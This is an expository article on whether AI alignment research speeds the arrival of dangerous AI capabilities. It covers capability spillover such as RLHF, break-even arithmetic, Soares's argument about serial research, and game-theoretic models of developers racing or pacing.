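# Models in which AI safety research brings forward the arrival of dangerous capabilities

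## How safety research can change when dangerous AI arrives

Alignment research, or safety research, is meant to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend and to prevent catastrophic failure. Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety. People who worry about advanced AI usually want more alignment research because they fear that developers will build a system more capable than any human, with goals that nobody intended, and permanently lose control of it.

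A smaller literature examines whether alignment research also brings dangerous AI closer. An alignment method can make AI products more useful, and the revenue from those products can fund larger models. A laboratory with a reputation for caution can attract investors and engineers who go on to build more capable systems. If such effects are large enough, a piece of safety work could leave the world with less time to prepare and no safer than before, but if they are small, avoiding such work would mean losing safety research that the world needs.

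### The race picture

Discussions of the problem usually start from a race in which safety knowledge must reach the level needed to handle a dangerous system before capability research produces one. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this race in terms of each developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built or deployed, and its "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The developer avoids disaster as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation shows how close the frontier is to the limit of that range, and "capability restraint" is the ability to stop before crossing it. Carlsmith compares this to an expedition through a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The party has a heat lamp to melt the slime and a weak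 torch to find it, and must be able to stand still while the lamp melts it.

Suppose that handling a dangerous system takes 60 more units of safety knowledge than researchers have today. They produce 5 units a year, which is the safety pace, and the system will appear in ten years. By then they will have added 50 units and be 10 short. If capability research goes twice as fast, the system will appear in five years, when they will have added only 25 units and be 35 short. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use this reasoning against the view that states should hurry to build human-level AI first. They point out that if development doubles in speed, researchers get half as long to work with the systems at each capability level, so they should expect to make less safety progress before the next level arrives.

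### A date fixed from outside

The arrival date is the date at which AI first reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Models with exogenous arrival assume that chips, investment and developers' ambitions determine this date, and that safety effort has no influence on it. For example, a model might set arrival at ten years and keep that figure fixed regardless of how much safety research is done. The assumption is convenient because a forecaster can estimate the date separately from everything else. It is also a fair first approximation while alignment researchers are a small minority of the people working on AI.

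The problem with assuming a fixed arrival date is that it rules out harm from safety work in advance. Let *T* be the years until arrival, *e* the safety effort and *s*(*e*) the pace of safety progress that effort produces. The safety knowledge gained between now and arrival is then *s*(*e*) × *T*. Because *T* is fixed, anything that raises the pace raises the total. If arrival is 10 years away, an extra team that raises the pace from 5 units a year to 5.5 raises the total from 50 units to 55. A mediocre project helps a little, and even a useless one does no harm. A critic can still argue that the money would have done more good elsewhere, but not that the project made things worse by hastening the danger, because the calculation leaves out that effect.

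Whether the assumption of exogenous arrival holds, so that safety research leaves arrival dates unchanged, depends on where the resources for safety work come from. Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) presents an economic model of a laboratory that divides its compute, the processing capacity of its chips, among capability research, safety research and paying customers. In the starting case, which Gan calls full speed, capability research gets 50 percent, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. If the laboratory takes extra safety compute from its customers, capability research keeps its share and every new capability arrives on its original date. In the baseline scenario, the extra safety work then cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Gan presents these figures as the results of a scenario built on risk judgments, not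 as estimates of the real probability. If the laboratory takes the compute from capability research instead, the frontier advances more slowly and each capability arrives later.

Safety research can delay or hasten the arrival of dangerous AI. It delays arrival when it competes with capabilities research for chips or good researchers. The concern in the rest of the literature is that it hastens arrival. Even in Gan's customer-funded case, safety research leaves the dates unchanged only as long as it produces no capability progress.

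### A date that depends on safety effort

Under endogenous arrival, the date depends on choices inside the model, here on safety effort. The stock of safety knowledge at arrival becomes *s*(*e*) × *T*(*e*), so effort affects both the pace of research and the time available. The extra team from the earlier example raises the pace to 5.5 units a year. If its methods also bring the dangerous system forward by six months, researchers have 9.5 years and finish with 52.25 units, more than the 50 they would have had without the team. If the methods bring the system forward by a full year, researchers finish with 49.5 units, and the world would have been slightly better off without the team. The break-even point is between six months and a year, where the lost time exactly offsets the gain from extra safety work.

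The most direct way safety work can change when dangerous AI arrives is through capability spillover, the part of the work that also speeds up capability research. Spillover can happen because a safety method makes an existing model more useful. It can also happen because the method makes the next model cheaper or easier to train, as when researchers studying a network's internal workings notice a flaw in the training procedure and capability researchers fix it.

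The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. After its first round of training, a language model has learned to predict the next word in a large body of text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. To change this, developers have the model write several answers to the same request and ask people which they prefer. They use many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to answers people would choose. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, since the language model could otherwise start producing strange text that the reward model overrates.

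RLHF appealed to alignment researchers because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could never write down as a formula. It also makes a model much more pleasant to use. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and people in the field still disagree about how much this changed when dangerous AI will arrive. Carlsmith notes that a more detailed version of his model would separate safety, in the sense of avoiding loss of control, from "elicitation", which roughly means getting a system to do the useful work it is capable of. RLHF serves both purposes, so it is hard to classify as one or the other.

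The same difficulty arises outside RLHF. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, proposes a law that would make AI companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The group expects regulators to have great trouble telling safety research from capability research, because most research will probably be a mixture of the two. It therefore wants companies to publish what they do with the safety compute, so that a company sneaking in capability work would fund that work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. In its projections, the group assumes that the 25 percent advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of capability compute would.

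Assuming one unit of safety compute counts as a fifth of a unit of capability compute, the spillover under the proposed law doubles the compute that effectively goes to capability research, from 5 percent to 10. In Gan's full-speed laboratory, the 5 percent in safety research adds only one percentage point to the 50 percent already in capability research. In Gan's baseline, the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, so capability research would go about 40 percent faster under the law than without the spillover, but only about 1 percent faster in the full-speed laboratory. The effect of a spillover therefore depends heavily on how much capability research is already under way.

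### Money and confidence

Safety work can also make dangerous AI arrive sooner even when it contains nothing a capability researcher could use. In the investment channel, safety work or a reputation for safety speeds up AI development by attracting money, staff or competition. A company with a more reliable model wins customers and uses the revenue to buy chips. Engineers who would hesitate to join a reckless company join a careful one. Competitors see the sales and raise their own spending.

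A laboratory that gains revenue from a reputation for safety can readily spend it on capability research. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic, a developer with a strong public emphasis on safety, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan also reports that, according to one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. This evidence does not show that safety attracted the customers.

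Developers may also go faster because they believe that their systems have become safer. For example, a company might refuse to release a system until it puts the risk of disaster below 5 percent. Existing methods give an estimate of 8 percent, but a new safety method brings it down to 4 percent, and the company releases the system. Although the company has followed its own rule, the public now bears a 4 percent risk that it would not have borne that year. Whether this leaves the public worse off depends on what would otherwise have happened, since a competitor might have released something worse in the meantime. The outcome is plainly bad if the new method only hides the symptoms of a fault, because it then lowers the estimate without reducing the risk.

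Developers do not respond in this way in every model. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress widens the range of conditions in which the firms can sustain a policy of waiting for safety to catch up, and narrows the range in which they can sustain an all-out race. This is partly because the firms don't have to wait as long. If they are a distance *D* above a threshold that rises at speed *g*, they must pause for *D*/*g*, so doubling the speed of safety progress halves the pause.

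Once the two firms are at the threshold and moving with it, their capability grows exactly as fast as safety progresses. Faster safety research therefore makes each further capability arrive earlier, but in the model this creates no risk and leaves nobody worse off. The model leaves out the other routes to earlier arrival, since Fudenberg and Koh set the speed of safety progress from outside the model and give the firms no way to use safety research to improve their technology.

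### What would have happened anyway

Each of these effects should be measured against what would have happened if the safety researchers had done something else. Replaceability is the extent to which others would soon have done the same work anyway. Suppose an alignment team publishes a training method in 2020 that a product team elsewhere would have found in 2021. The method is then available one year earlier, and the acceleration is what that extra year added to capability progress, which may be far less than everything the method eventually made possible. The same reasoning applies to an investment if the investor would otherwise have put the money into AI a year later.

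If others would soon have done the same research, it deserves less blame for speeding up dangerous capabilities and less credit for improving safety, though seldom by equal amounts. Companies have strong reasons to develop methods that help sell their products, and less reason to study failures that will appear only in much more capable systems. A research programme can therefore combine commercially useful work that others would soon have done with safety work that they would not. Such a programme speeds up capabilities only a little and contributes a lot to safety. The reverse can happen if the safety lessons would have been easy to learn later and early publicity set off a race.

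In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom argued that people probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that they can affect how fast various technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He proposed a policy of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of other technologies. For example, it is better to have a vaccine before an engineered virus, even if both arrive sooner than they otherwise would. Gan describes moving compute between safety and capability research as a quantitative form of this policy.

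Applied to alignment, Bostrom's idea means considering when dangerous AI arrives relative to the means of controlling it, rather than its arrival date alone. A project that brings a dangerous system forward by a month may still be worth doing if it brings the means of controlling that system forward by a year. The idea is easiest to follow when the protective and dangerous technologies are separate, as a vaccine and a virus are. With RLHF they are the same procedure, so nobody can speed up the protective part while holding back the rest.

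### Three questions that people run together

To test whether safety work accelerates capability research through technical spillover, an experimenter can train a model with and without an alignment method and compare what the two versions can do. Finding no difference would be evidence against spillover, but the method could still accelerate research by attracting investors or making developers bolder.

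It is harder to estimate how much safety research has accelerated the arrival of dangerous AI, because the estimate should be in days or months of calendar time and must account for replaceability. A method can transform a product and still barely change the arrival date if something else was holding back dangerous capabilities, or if a substitute would soon have been available anyway.

The evidence is thinnest on whether the acceleration outweighs the benefit. Answering that question requires estimating the value of the safety knowledge gained as well as the time lost. It also requires allowing for the possibility that alignment researchers learn faster when they have more capable systems to study and work with, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss as an argument for speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same model of hazard as Gan, treats the protection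 that a month of safety research provides as its central unknown, and says that nobody has measured it in units of hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month. Two people can agree that an alignment method brought dangerous AI forward by a week and still disagree about whether anyone should have developed it, because they disagree about whether it taught researchers something about controlling such a system or only about making one commercially viable.

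## How much acceleration cancels the benefit of alignment work

A piece of safety work leaves the world no safer if it adds no more safety knowledge than is lost by dangerous AI arriving sooner. This break-even point is easy to calculate when safety and capability research both advance at a steady pace. Let *A* be the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous. If capabilities advance by *v* units a year, dangerous AI arrives in *A*/*v* years. If safety research adds *g* units of knowledge a year, it will have added *gA*/*v* units by then.

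Now suppose a project raises the safety pace by a fraction *p* and the capability pace by a fraction *q*. Researchers produce *g*(1 + *p*) units a year for *A*/(*v*(1 + *q*)) years, which gives them a total of

*gA*/*v* × (1 + *p*)/(1 + *q*).

The project has a net benefit only if the percentage by which it speeds up safety research (*p*) is larger than the percentage by which it speeds up capability research (*q*). It breaks even when the two are equal. This derivation is an illustration rather than a published result, though alignment researchers have discussed similar rules of thumb online for years.

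The table takes *A* = 10, *v* = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

| Change in safety pace | Change in capability pace | Years to arrival | Safety knowledge on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| +2% | +0.5% | 9.95 | 5.07 |
| +2% | +2% | 9.80 | 5.00 |
| +2% | +3% | 9.71 | 4.95 |

The extra team in the earlier example adds 10 percent to the safety pace, so under this rule it breaks even if it also adds 10 percent to the capability pace. That increase would bring a system due in ten years forward by just under 11 months.

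Researchers sometimes defend a project by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities, but nobody has a unit that measures both a better understanding of a model's goals and a faster chip. Expressing each contribution as a percentage of what its own field produces avoids this problem. It also removes the need to decide whether a method is "really" alignment or capability research. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a post on the forum LessWrong, judges RLHF in this way and criticises it for yielding too little alignment for the acceleration it causes. According to the post, RLHF helps a lot with the alignment that a company needs to sell a model, but not much with the alignment that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

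That criticism affects how *p* should be counted. Suppose a project raises the output of safety research by 2 percent, but only a tenth of its results bear on controlling a dangerous system. Its useful contribution is then 0.2 percent, and the 0.5 percent acceleration that looked harmless in the table leaves researchers with 4.99 units instead of 5.00.

### Why a small safety field makes the condition easier to meet

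One person is a much larger share of a small field than of a large one. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay written when OpenAI had about 400 employees, gives rough guesses that at least 100,000 people worked on machine learning and that they outnumbered alignment researchers by about 300 to 1. On those figures, there were about 330 alignment researchers, so one more person would have increased their number by 0.3 percent but the number of capability researchers by only 0.001 percent. If output is proportional to headcount, an average safety researcher who also helped capability research as much as a full-time capability researcher would still have increased safety output by a percentage about 300 times larger than the increase in capability output.

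According to the essay, OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven people, so adding one more would have enlarged the team by 14 percent and the company by a quarter of a percent. These counts are years out of date, and the proportional advantage of adding a safety researcher shrinks as the safety field grows.

Headcounts probably make safety work look better than it is, because a few methods account for much of the progress in AI. At a ratio of 300 to 1, a safety researcher would cancel her own contribution only if her spillover matched the work of 300 average capability researchers. That is implausible for a typical paper on the inner workings of a small model, but much more plausible for a training method that every large developer adopts. Commercial demand also draws safety work towards such methods. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen 2024) treats this as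 part of the alignment problem, which it redefines as aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, including the market, with differential technological development.

But researchers are only one source of capability progress. *Alignment and capabilities*, a forum discussion of how the two differ, lists cheaper chips, better connections between them, and software such as CUDA and PyTorch, which developers use to program chips and build neural networks. All of these speed up capabilities without advancing alignment. The more of that progress they account for, the smaller the percentage any one alignment method can add to its pace.

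### Break-even in days

People usually discuss acceleration in days or months, and the break-even condition can be stated in the same units. A programme that adds 1 percent to today's pace of safety work for five years (1,826 days) contributes about 18 days of the field's work. If the field's pace stays roughly constant, each day of acceleration removes one day of its work, so the programme breaks even if it brings the arrival of dangerous capabilities forward by about 18 days.

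Acceleration removes days from the end of the period, when the field may be much larger. If the pace of safety work has tripled by then, each lost day removes as much work as three days at today's pace, and bringing arrival forward by about 6 days cancels the benefit of the same programme.

Nobody can predict the arrival of dangerous AI to within a week, so we can't check directly whether a programme has passed this limit, but the figures are still useful for judging scale. In a field of 330 safety researchers, a programme that adds 1 percent is about three people. Three average capability researchers out of 100,000, working for the same five years, would bring arrival forward by little more than an hour if progress were proportional to headcount. The three safety researchers could therefore help capability research far more than three average capability researchers do before they brought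 arrival forward by 18 days. A programme that contributes to a new generation of products could easily have that large an effect.

### Soares's objection: some research cannot be hurried

The discussion so far treats safety knowledge as a single stock that grows faster when more people work on it. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its theoretical work on alignment, argues that the most important part of this knowledge does not grow this way. He thinks most projects defended as advancing alignment more than capabilities do more harm than good.

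He supposes that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities in all areas, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year chunks. That could mean 180 people working for five years or, more realistically in his view, 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four chunks that each take 25 years of serial time, meaning calendar time that extra staff cannot shorten. Since the four chunks can run at the same time, the work takes at least 25 years.

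If AGI is 26 years away, researchers who start now can finish the 25 years of serial work with a year to spare. If a project brings AGI forward by two years, they have only 24 years and fail, even if the project completes all 900 years of parallel work. In the terms used above, a 4 percent increase in the capability pace shortens the time to arrival from 26 years to exactly 25. Researchers can still finish the serial work if the increase is no larger than that, but beyond it they fail however much the project raises the safety pace.

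Soares classes the close study of how existing AI systems behave as mostly parallel work, because many people can do it at once, and developing theories of minds and optimisation as serial work. His examples of serial work are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks depended on someone withdrawing for years to rework the basic concepts. He also thinks that technical fields often build on slightly wrong ideas, which only a new generation, trained in those ideas but less attached to them, can replace. If alignment needs three such replacements, a rush of money and talent in the last five years before AGI will come too late.

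He is still fairly positive about theoretical work on the foundations of agency, even where it might advance capabilities, because it contributes to the serial part of alignment work and the people doing it rarely publish record-breaking AI systems. But he warns that although unusual research is less likely to hasten AGI, it may hasten it by more if it does, because nobody else was about to have the same idea.

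### How well the objection holds up

Soares is surely right that some research takes a minimum amount of time. He is less convincing when he claims that the remaining alignment work is largely of this kind and the remaining capability work is not.

Several commenters on his post questioned this. One asked whether Soares had a similar model for building AGI. If capability research also has serial steps, safety work that speeds up only the parallel part does not change the arrival date. For example, if developers must wait eight years for power stations and chip factories, a training method that saves them a year of experiments may not bring AGI any sooner. The commenter suspected Soares would answer that AGI needs few or no further serial steps, because developers can build it by enlarging and adjusting existing systems. In that case, almost any safety work that also helps capability research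 would bring AGI closer. Another commenter thought that little besides training larger models affects the date, so research into prompts or the inner workings of models would hardly change it.

A further reply was that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical science, which may be unusually serial. Engineering is easier to speed up with more people, as happened in wartime technology programmes. The response in the same thread was that engineers need a well-specified problem, which alignment does not yet have. On this view, many engineers can work in parallel only after someone finds a framework that explains how aligning an AGI could work even in principle. This argument defends Soares's model only if the framework has to come first. Researchers might never need a complete theory if they can learn to control each generation of systems by trial and error, then use those systems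 to help control the next. This process, which one commenter called "alignment escape velocity", depends on whether earlier capabilities also speed up safety research.

Serial theory and parallel experiment also can't be cleanly separated, because experiments can form a sequence in which each depends on the last. A commenter who defended interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, argued that learning to interpret today's language models was partly serial work. This work also had to wait for suitable systems. Researchers could make little sense of the features that small image networks learned from handwritten digits, but they could understand most of the features in larger networks trained on varied photographs. Someone who avoids experiments to protect serial time could therefore be delaying serial work.

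It is also hard to know in advance which research is serial. Another participant in the discussion observed that advice to put serial work first is less useful if people allocate researchers badly, or if they need the results of parallel work to decide where to assign them. Suppose four theorists each spend 25 years on a different problem, and a cheap experiment in the second year would have shown that two of the problems did not matter. The experiment is parallel work by Soares's definition, but skipping it would waste nearly 50 person-years of scarce serial work.

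### A deadline nobody can date

Soares's example is persuasive largely because of its dates. AGI is due one year after the serial work can finish, so bringing AGI forward by two years means the work can't be finished in time. Real forecasts spread AGI's arrival over many years, so a small acceleration only slightly lowers the chance of finishing. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2 percent chance that AGI will arrive in any particular year around the 25-year mark. A project that brings AGI forward by two years then lowers the chance of finishing the serial work by about 4 percentage points. A project that brings it forward by 18 days lowers the chance by about a tenth of a point, and is worth doing if its parallel work raises the chance of success by more than that.

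If AGI is only ten or fifteen years away, 25 years of serial work cannot finish in time, so a project that brings AGI two years closer does that work no harm. If AGI can be aligned without the serial work, only parallel research matters and the ordinary break-even condition applies. If not, AGI would have to be delayed by ten years or more, which a few alignment researchers cannot bring about by keeping their results to themselves.

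Soares partly anticipates this. He says that decades is more time than his median forecast allows, but that when he imagines the future going well, he expects there to have been more time. It makes sense for him to plan for a world where his efforts can succeed, even if it is not the most likely one. But his efforts could also succeed if alignment turns out to need much less than 25 years of serial work. Methods with heavy spillover do the most harm if AGI comes late and the problem is hard, and may do the most good if AGI comes early and the problem is easier than Soares believes. A planner who considers only the first case will reject too many of these methods.

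*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer 307th, argues against what it calls individual withdrawal, which includes staying out of AI companies and withholding alignment results for fear of speeding up capabilities. MIRI, for example, decided in 2018 to keep most of its research private by default. 307th argues that withdrawal does a lot of harm for a minor slowdown, because it leaves leading companies with fewer employees who worry about catastrophe, alignment researchers with less computing power and less knowledge of the best systems, and governments with advice from an AI profession that sees no danger. 307th gives no figure for the slowdown and leaves readers to estimate it, so the essay cannot show that withdrawal fails the break-even test, but it does identify losses that anyone applying the test should include.

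One respondent to 307th agreed that many of these costs were real but objected to treating the question as all or nothing. A researcher can work on an idea without publishing it. If anybody building AGI would have to discover the idea, she can wait until someone else publishes it and then discuss its safety implications openly. This removes most of the spillover and delays the safety benefit only until others catch up. It works less well for ideas that other alignment researchers need now, because secrecy slows safety research too.

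### When the paces are uncertain or changing

Uncertainty about how much safety knowledge is enough doesn't change the break-even point, because more knowledge is never worse, whatever the requirement. Suppose a forecaster thinks the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 units. Raising safety knowledge from 5.00 units to 5.07 improves the chance of a safe outcome by a little under 0.4 percentage points, and lowering it to 4.95 reduces the chance by about a quarter of a point. If researchers knew that the requirement was 8 units, neither change would affect the chance of a safe outcome.

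Uncertainty about everyone else's progress can move the break-even point. Suppose researchers know that they need 8 units of safety by the time capability reaches 10, but not how fast other people will work. A small project can decide the outcome only if the rest of the world is already close to success, producing about 0.8 units of safety for each unit of capability. To help in that situation, the project must add more than 0.8 units of safety for each unit of capability it adds. If others were known to continue at the current paces of 0.5 for safety and 1 for capability, the threshold would be only 0.5. Someone who is equally uncertain about others' progress but thinks safety requires 20 units should use a threshold of 2. Pessimists can therefore reject a project that optimists support, even when they agree on what it will produce.

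Growth in the safety field also raises the break-even point, because acceleration removes time from the end of the period, when safety work is fastest. Suppose the safety pace climbs steadily from 0.5 units a year today to 1.5 at arrival in ten years, for a total of 10 units. A project that raises the capability pace by 1 percent brings arrival forward by about 36 days. This removes about 1.5 percent of the total safety work, so the project has to add 1.5 percent to break even. In general, the break-even percentage is the percentage of acceleration multiplied by the final safety pace and divided by the average safety pace.

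Growth in capability research reduces the acceleration caused by a one-off spillover from safety work. Suppose a safety team publishes a trick that saves capability researchers 30 days at today's pace. If they are working three times as fast by the time dangerous AI arrives, the trick brings its arrival forward by only 10 days. This reduction doesn't occur if the trick speeds up all later capability research, because the savings then grow with the research.

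### Danger before and after arrival

The simple condition counts safety knowledge on a single day, as though all the danger arrived at once. Some danger, called step hazard, does come with each increase in capability, because a new system may do something nobody has prepared for. State hazard builds up for as long as people have a system at a given level, since it could fail or someone could misuse it in any month.

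A project that speeds up both safety research and capabilities by 2 percent is at the break-even point. Researchers know as much at each level of capability as they would have without the project, so each level is as dangerous as before. But the world spends about 2 percent less time at each level, so there is less time for something to go wrong. The project also helps if dangerous AI arrives before researchers are ready. If they have 5 units of safety knowledge and need 6, they take 24 months to close the gap at 0.5 units a year, and about two weeks less at the higher pace. On this reckoning, a project that only breaks even on safety knowledge does a little good.

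Calendar time can also protect people regardless of the pace of alignment research. Legislators need time to pass laws, and rival states need time to negotiate. One commenter on Soares's post hoped for adults with greatly enhanced intelligence in about 30 years, which more staff could not speed up much because the children would still need to grow up. If dangerous capabilities are ten years away, speeding up both alignment and capabilities research by 2 percent makes them arrive about ten weeks sooner. If governments would have used those weeks to agree on a limit to AI development, losing them could matter far more than the small reduction in state hazard.

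## Game-theoretic models of developers who respond to safety progress

The break-even condition includes only the acceleration that comes from a safety project's technical results. But developers may also speed up because their systems have become safer, even if the safety work does nothing to make capability research easier. Economists and political scientists study such responses with game theory, in which each player chooses its best action given what the others do. The players' choices form a Nash equilibrium when no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

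### Precautions as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Choosing less safety therefore improves a team's chance of winning but reduces the expected value of winning.

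How much the teams skimp on safety depends on their "enmity", or how much each dislikes a rival's success. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, two teams at full enmity each choose a safety level of 0.5. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. Two teams with half as much enmity both choose full safety.

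Armstrong and colleagues also find that risk falls whenever differences in capability matter more relative to precautions. They don't apply this to safety research, but a method that halves how much precautions lower a team's score has the same effect as doubling the spread of capabilities. Five teams would then choose a safety level of 0.4, and the risk would fall to 60 percent. They would give up the same amount of their score for safety as before, so all of the improvement would go into safety. Even if the teams responded differently, the model couldn't show an earlier arrival, because the scores determine who wins but not when.

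### Spending a safety improvement on performance

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. If it spends *P* units of compute on performance and *S* units on safety, then

performance *p* = *B* × *P*^β, and safety *s* = *A* × *S*^α / *p*^θ.

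Safety here means the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 4 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of research is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with compute.

The remaining quantity, θ, describes how much harder a better-performing system is to make safe. The elasticity of safety with respect to performance is −θ, so if θ is 2, raising performance by 1 percent lowers the odds of safety by about 2 percent unless the developer spends more on safety. θ can also be negative, meaning that higher performance raises the odds of safety. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe.

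Cheaper compute can make everyone less safe when θ is large. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds of safety are 4 to 1, and a fall in price leads developers to double the compute they buy for both safety and performance. The extra safety compute multiplies the odds by 1.41, but performance also rises by 41 percent. If θ is 2, the rise in performance cuts the odds by half, so the net effect is to lower them to about 2.8 to 1. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to about 4.8 to 1. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, cheaper compute lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β. They checked this by computing equilibria for many parameter values but did not prove it.

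Their experiments change the price of compute, but the same equations can show how developers would respond to a safety breakthrough. Suppose two identical developers have α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1, and each would lose as much in a disaster as the prize is worth. Each starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, so there is an 81 percent chance that neither causes one. A breakthrough then doubles *A*, so that the same safety spending on the same system doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster. If the developers changed nothing, the chance that neither causes a disaster would rise to about 90 percent. In the new equilibrium, however, they cut safety compute by about 23 percent and raise performance compute by about 51 percent. Performance rises by 23 percent, and the chance that neither causes a disaster reaches only 86 percent.

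The developers in this example turn roughly two-fifths of the safety gain into performance, because further safety spending has less risk left to remove and the prize is more likely to survive until someone collects it. If developers respond this way with each generation of systems, any given level of performance will arrive sooner. The two-fifths figure depends on the numbers chosen for the example and is not an estimate for real companies.

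Developers use the gain this way largely because of competition. Jensen and colleagues find that giving one developer sufficiently cheap compute makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rivals can no longer keep up and it can concentrate on safety. They add that the result would not strictly hold if developers also valued having advanced AI sooner for its own sake.

### When a breakthrough leaves total risk unchanged or higher

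Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Drivers who wear seatbelts may drive a little faster, though usually not fast enough to cancel the whole benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors in which AI companies can cancel the whole benefit of new safety knowledge. Everyone learns how to make systems safer with little loss of performance, but the companies use this knowledge to build more capable and riskier systems, and a few years later the systems they deploy are as dangerous as before.

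A safety improvement reduces risk if the companies are already building the most capable systems they can, because they cannot respond by adding performance. Small improvements may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, and least when they have been holding back because of the danger. In the latter case, total safety may start to rise only after alignment has become easy enough for the companies to reach the limit of their technology. Modeling Cooperation notes that the model leaves out the possibility that better safety encourages researchers to push this limit outwards. If that happens, even companies at the limit will respond to better safety by building more capable systems.

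In some versions of the model, a safety improvement raises total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it requires the improvement to work at every level of performance and the contest to have a particular mathematical form.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft about rival states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a broader range of cases in which safety insights can backfire. In each period, a state can deploy a technology or wait to understand it better. If it deploys, it chooses between a more capable version and a safer one. Suppose the capable version has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster and the safer version 5 percent, and a state prefers the safer one. If research then reduces the capable version's risk to 15 percent and the state switches to it, the danger the state creates triples. Everyone is safer than at the start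 only if further research brings the capable version's risk below 5 percent.

More hostile states might have chosen the capable version even at 30 percent, and the same research would then halve the danger. This is why Stafford and colleagues find that safety insights are more likely to reduce total risk when enmity is high, although enmity never makes a race safer. Their result and Modeling Cooperation's both depend on whether developers were holding back, because research can't cause a developer to take a risk it was already taking.

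### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

None of these models tracks capability over time in enough detail to date the arrival of a dangerous system. Fudenberg and Koh provide a simple way to do so. They start from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" and look for conditions under which profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, the fastest they can go. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which the firms cannot change. The firms face a hazard of disaster only when the frontier is above the threshold. As the gap between them grows, the hazard stays the same or rises, and pausing does not remove it until the threshold catches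 up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate *a* for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *b* for each unit of its rival's. Firms discount future profits, and when they weigh the harm from a disaster, they consider only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms considered other harms too.

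A racing firm always goes at speed 1. Under a pacing strategy, firms tied below the threshold race up to it, then advance with it at speed *g*. Firms tied somewhat above it pause. If one firm has fallen behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to stop and let it catch up. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, firms race even under this strategy, because waiting for safety would take too long.

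Fudenberg and Koh prove that the result depends on how dangerous racing is. They summarise the danger as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard under which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual risk.

- Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), racing is an equilibrium and firms that start tied at the threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
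- Above (1 − *g*)*a*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower limit comes from comparing two firms that both race with two that both pace. Racing adds 1 − *g* to each firm's speed and therefore (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) to its profit growth. If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms prefer racing. The upper limit applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever it does. Slowing to the threshold's speed reduces the firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)*a* without slowing the rival, so only a larger hazard makes slowing down worthwhile.

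Between the two limits, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, advocates of racing have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, each firm does best to pace if the other will pace in return, and to race if it won't.

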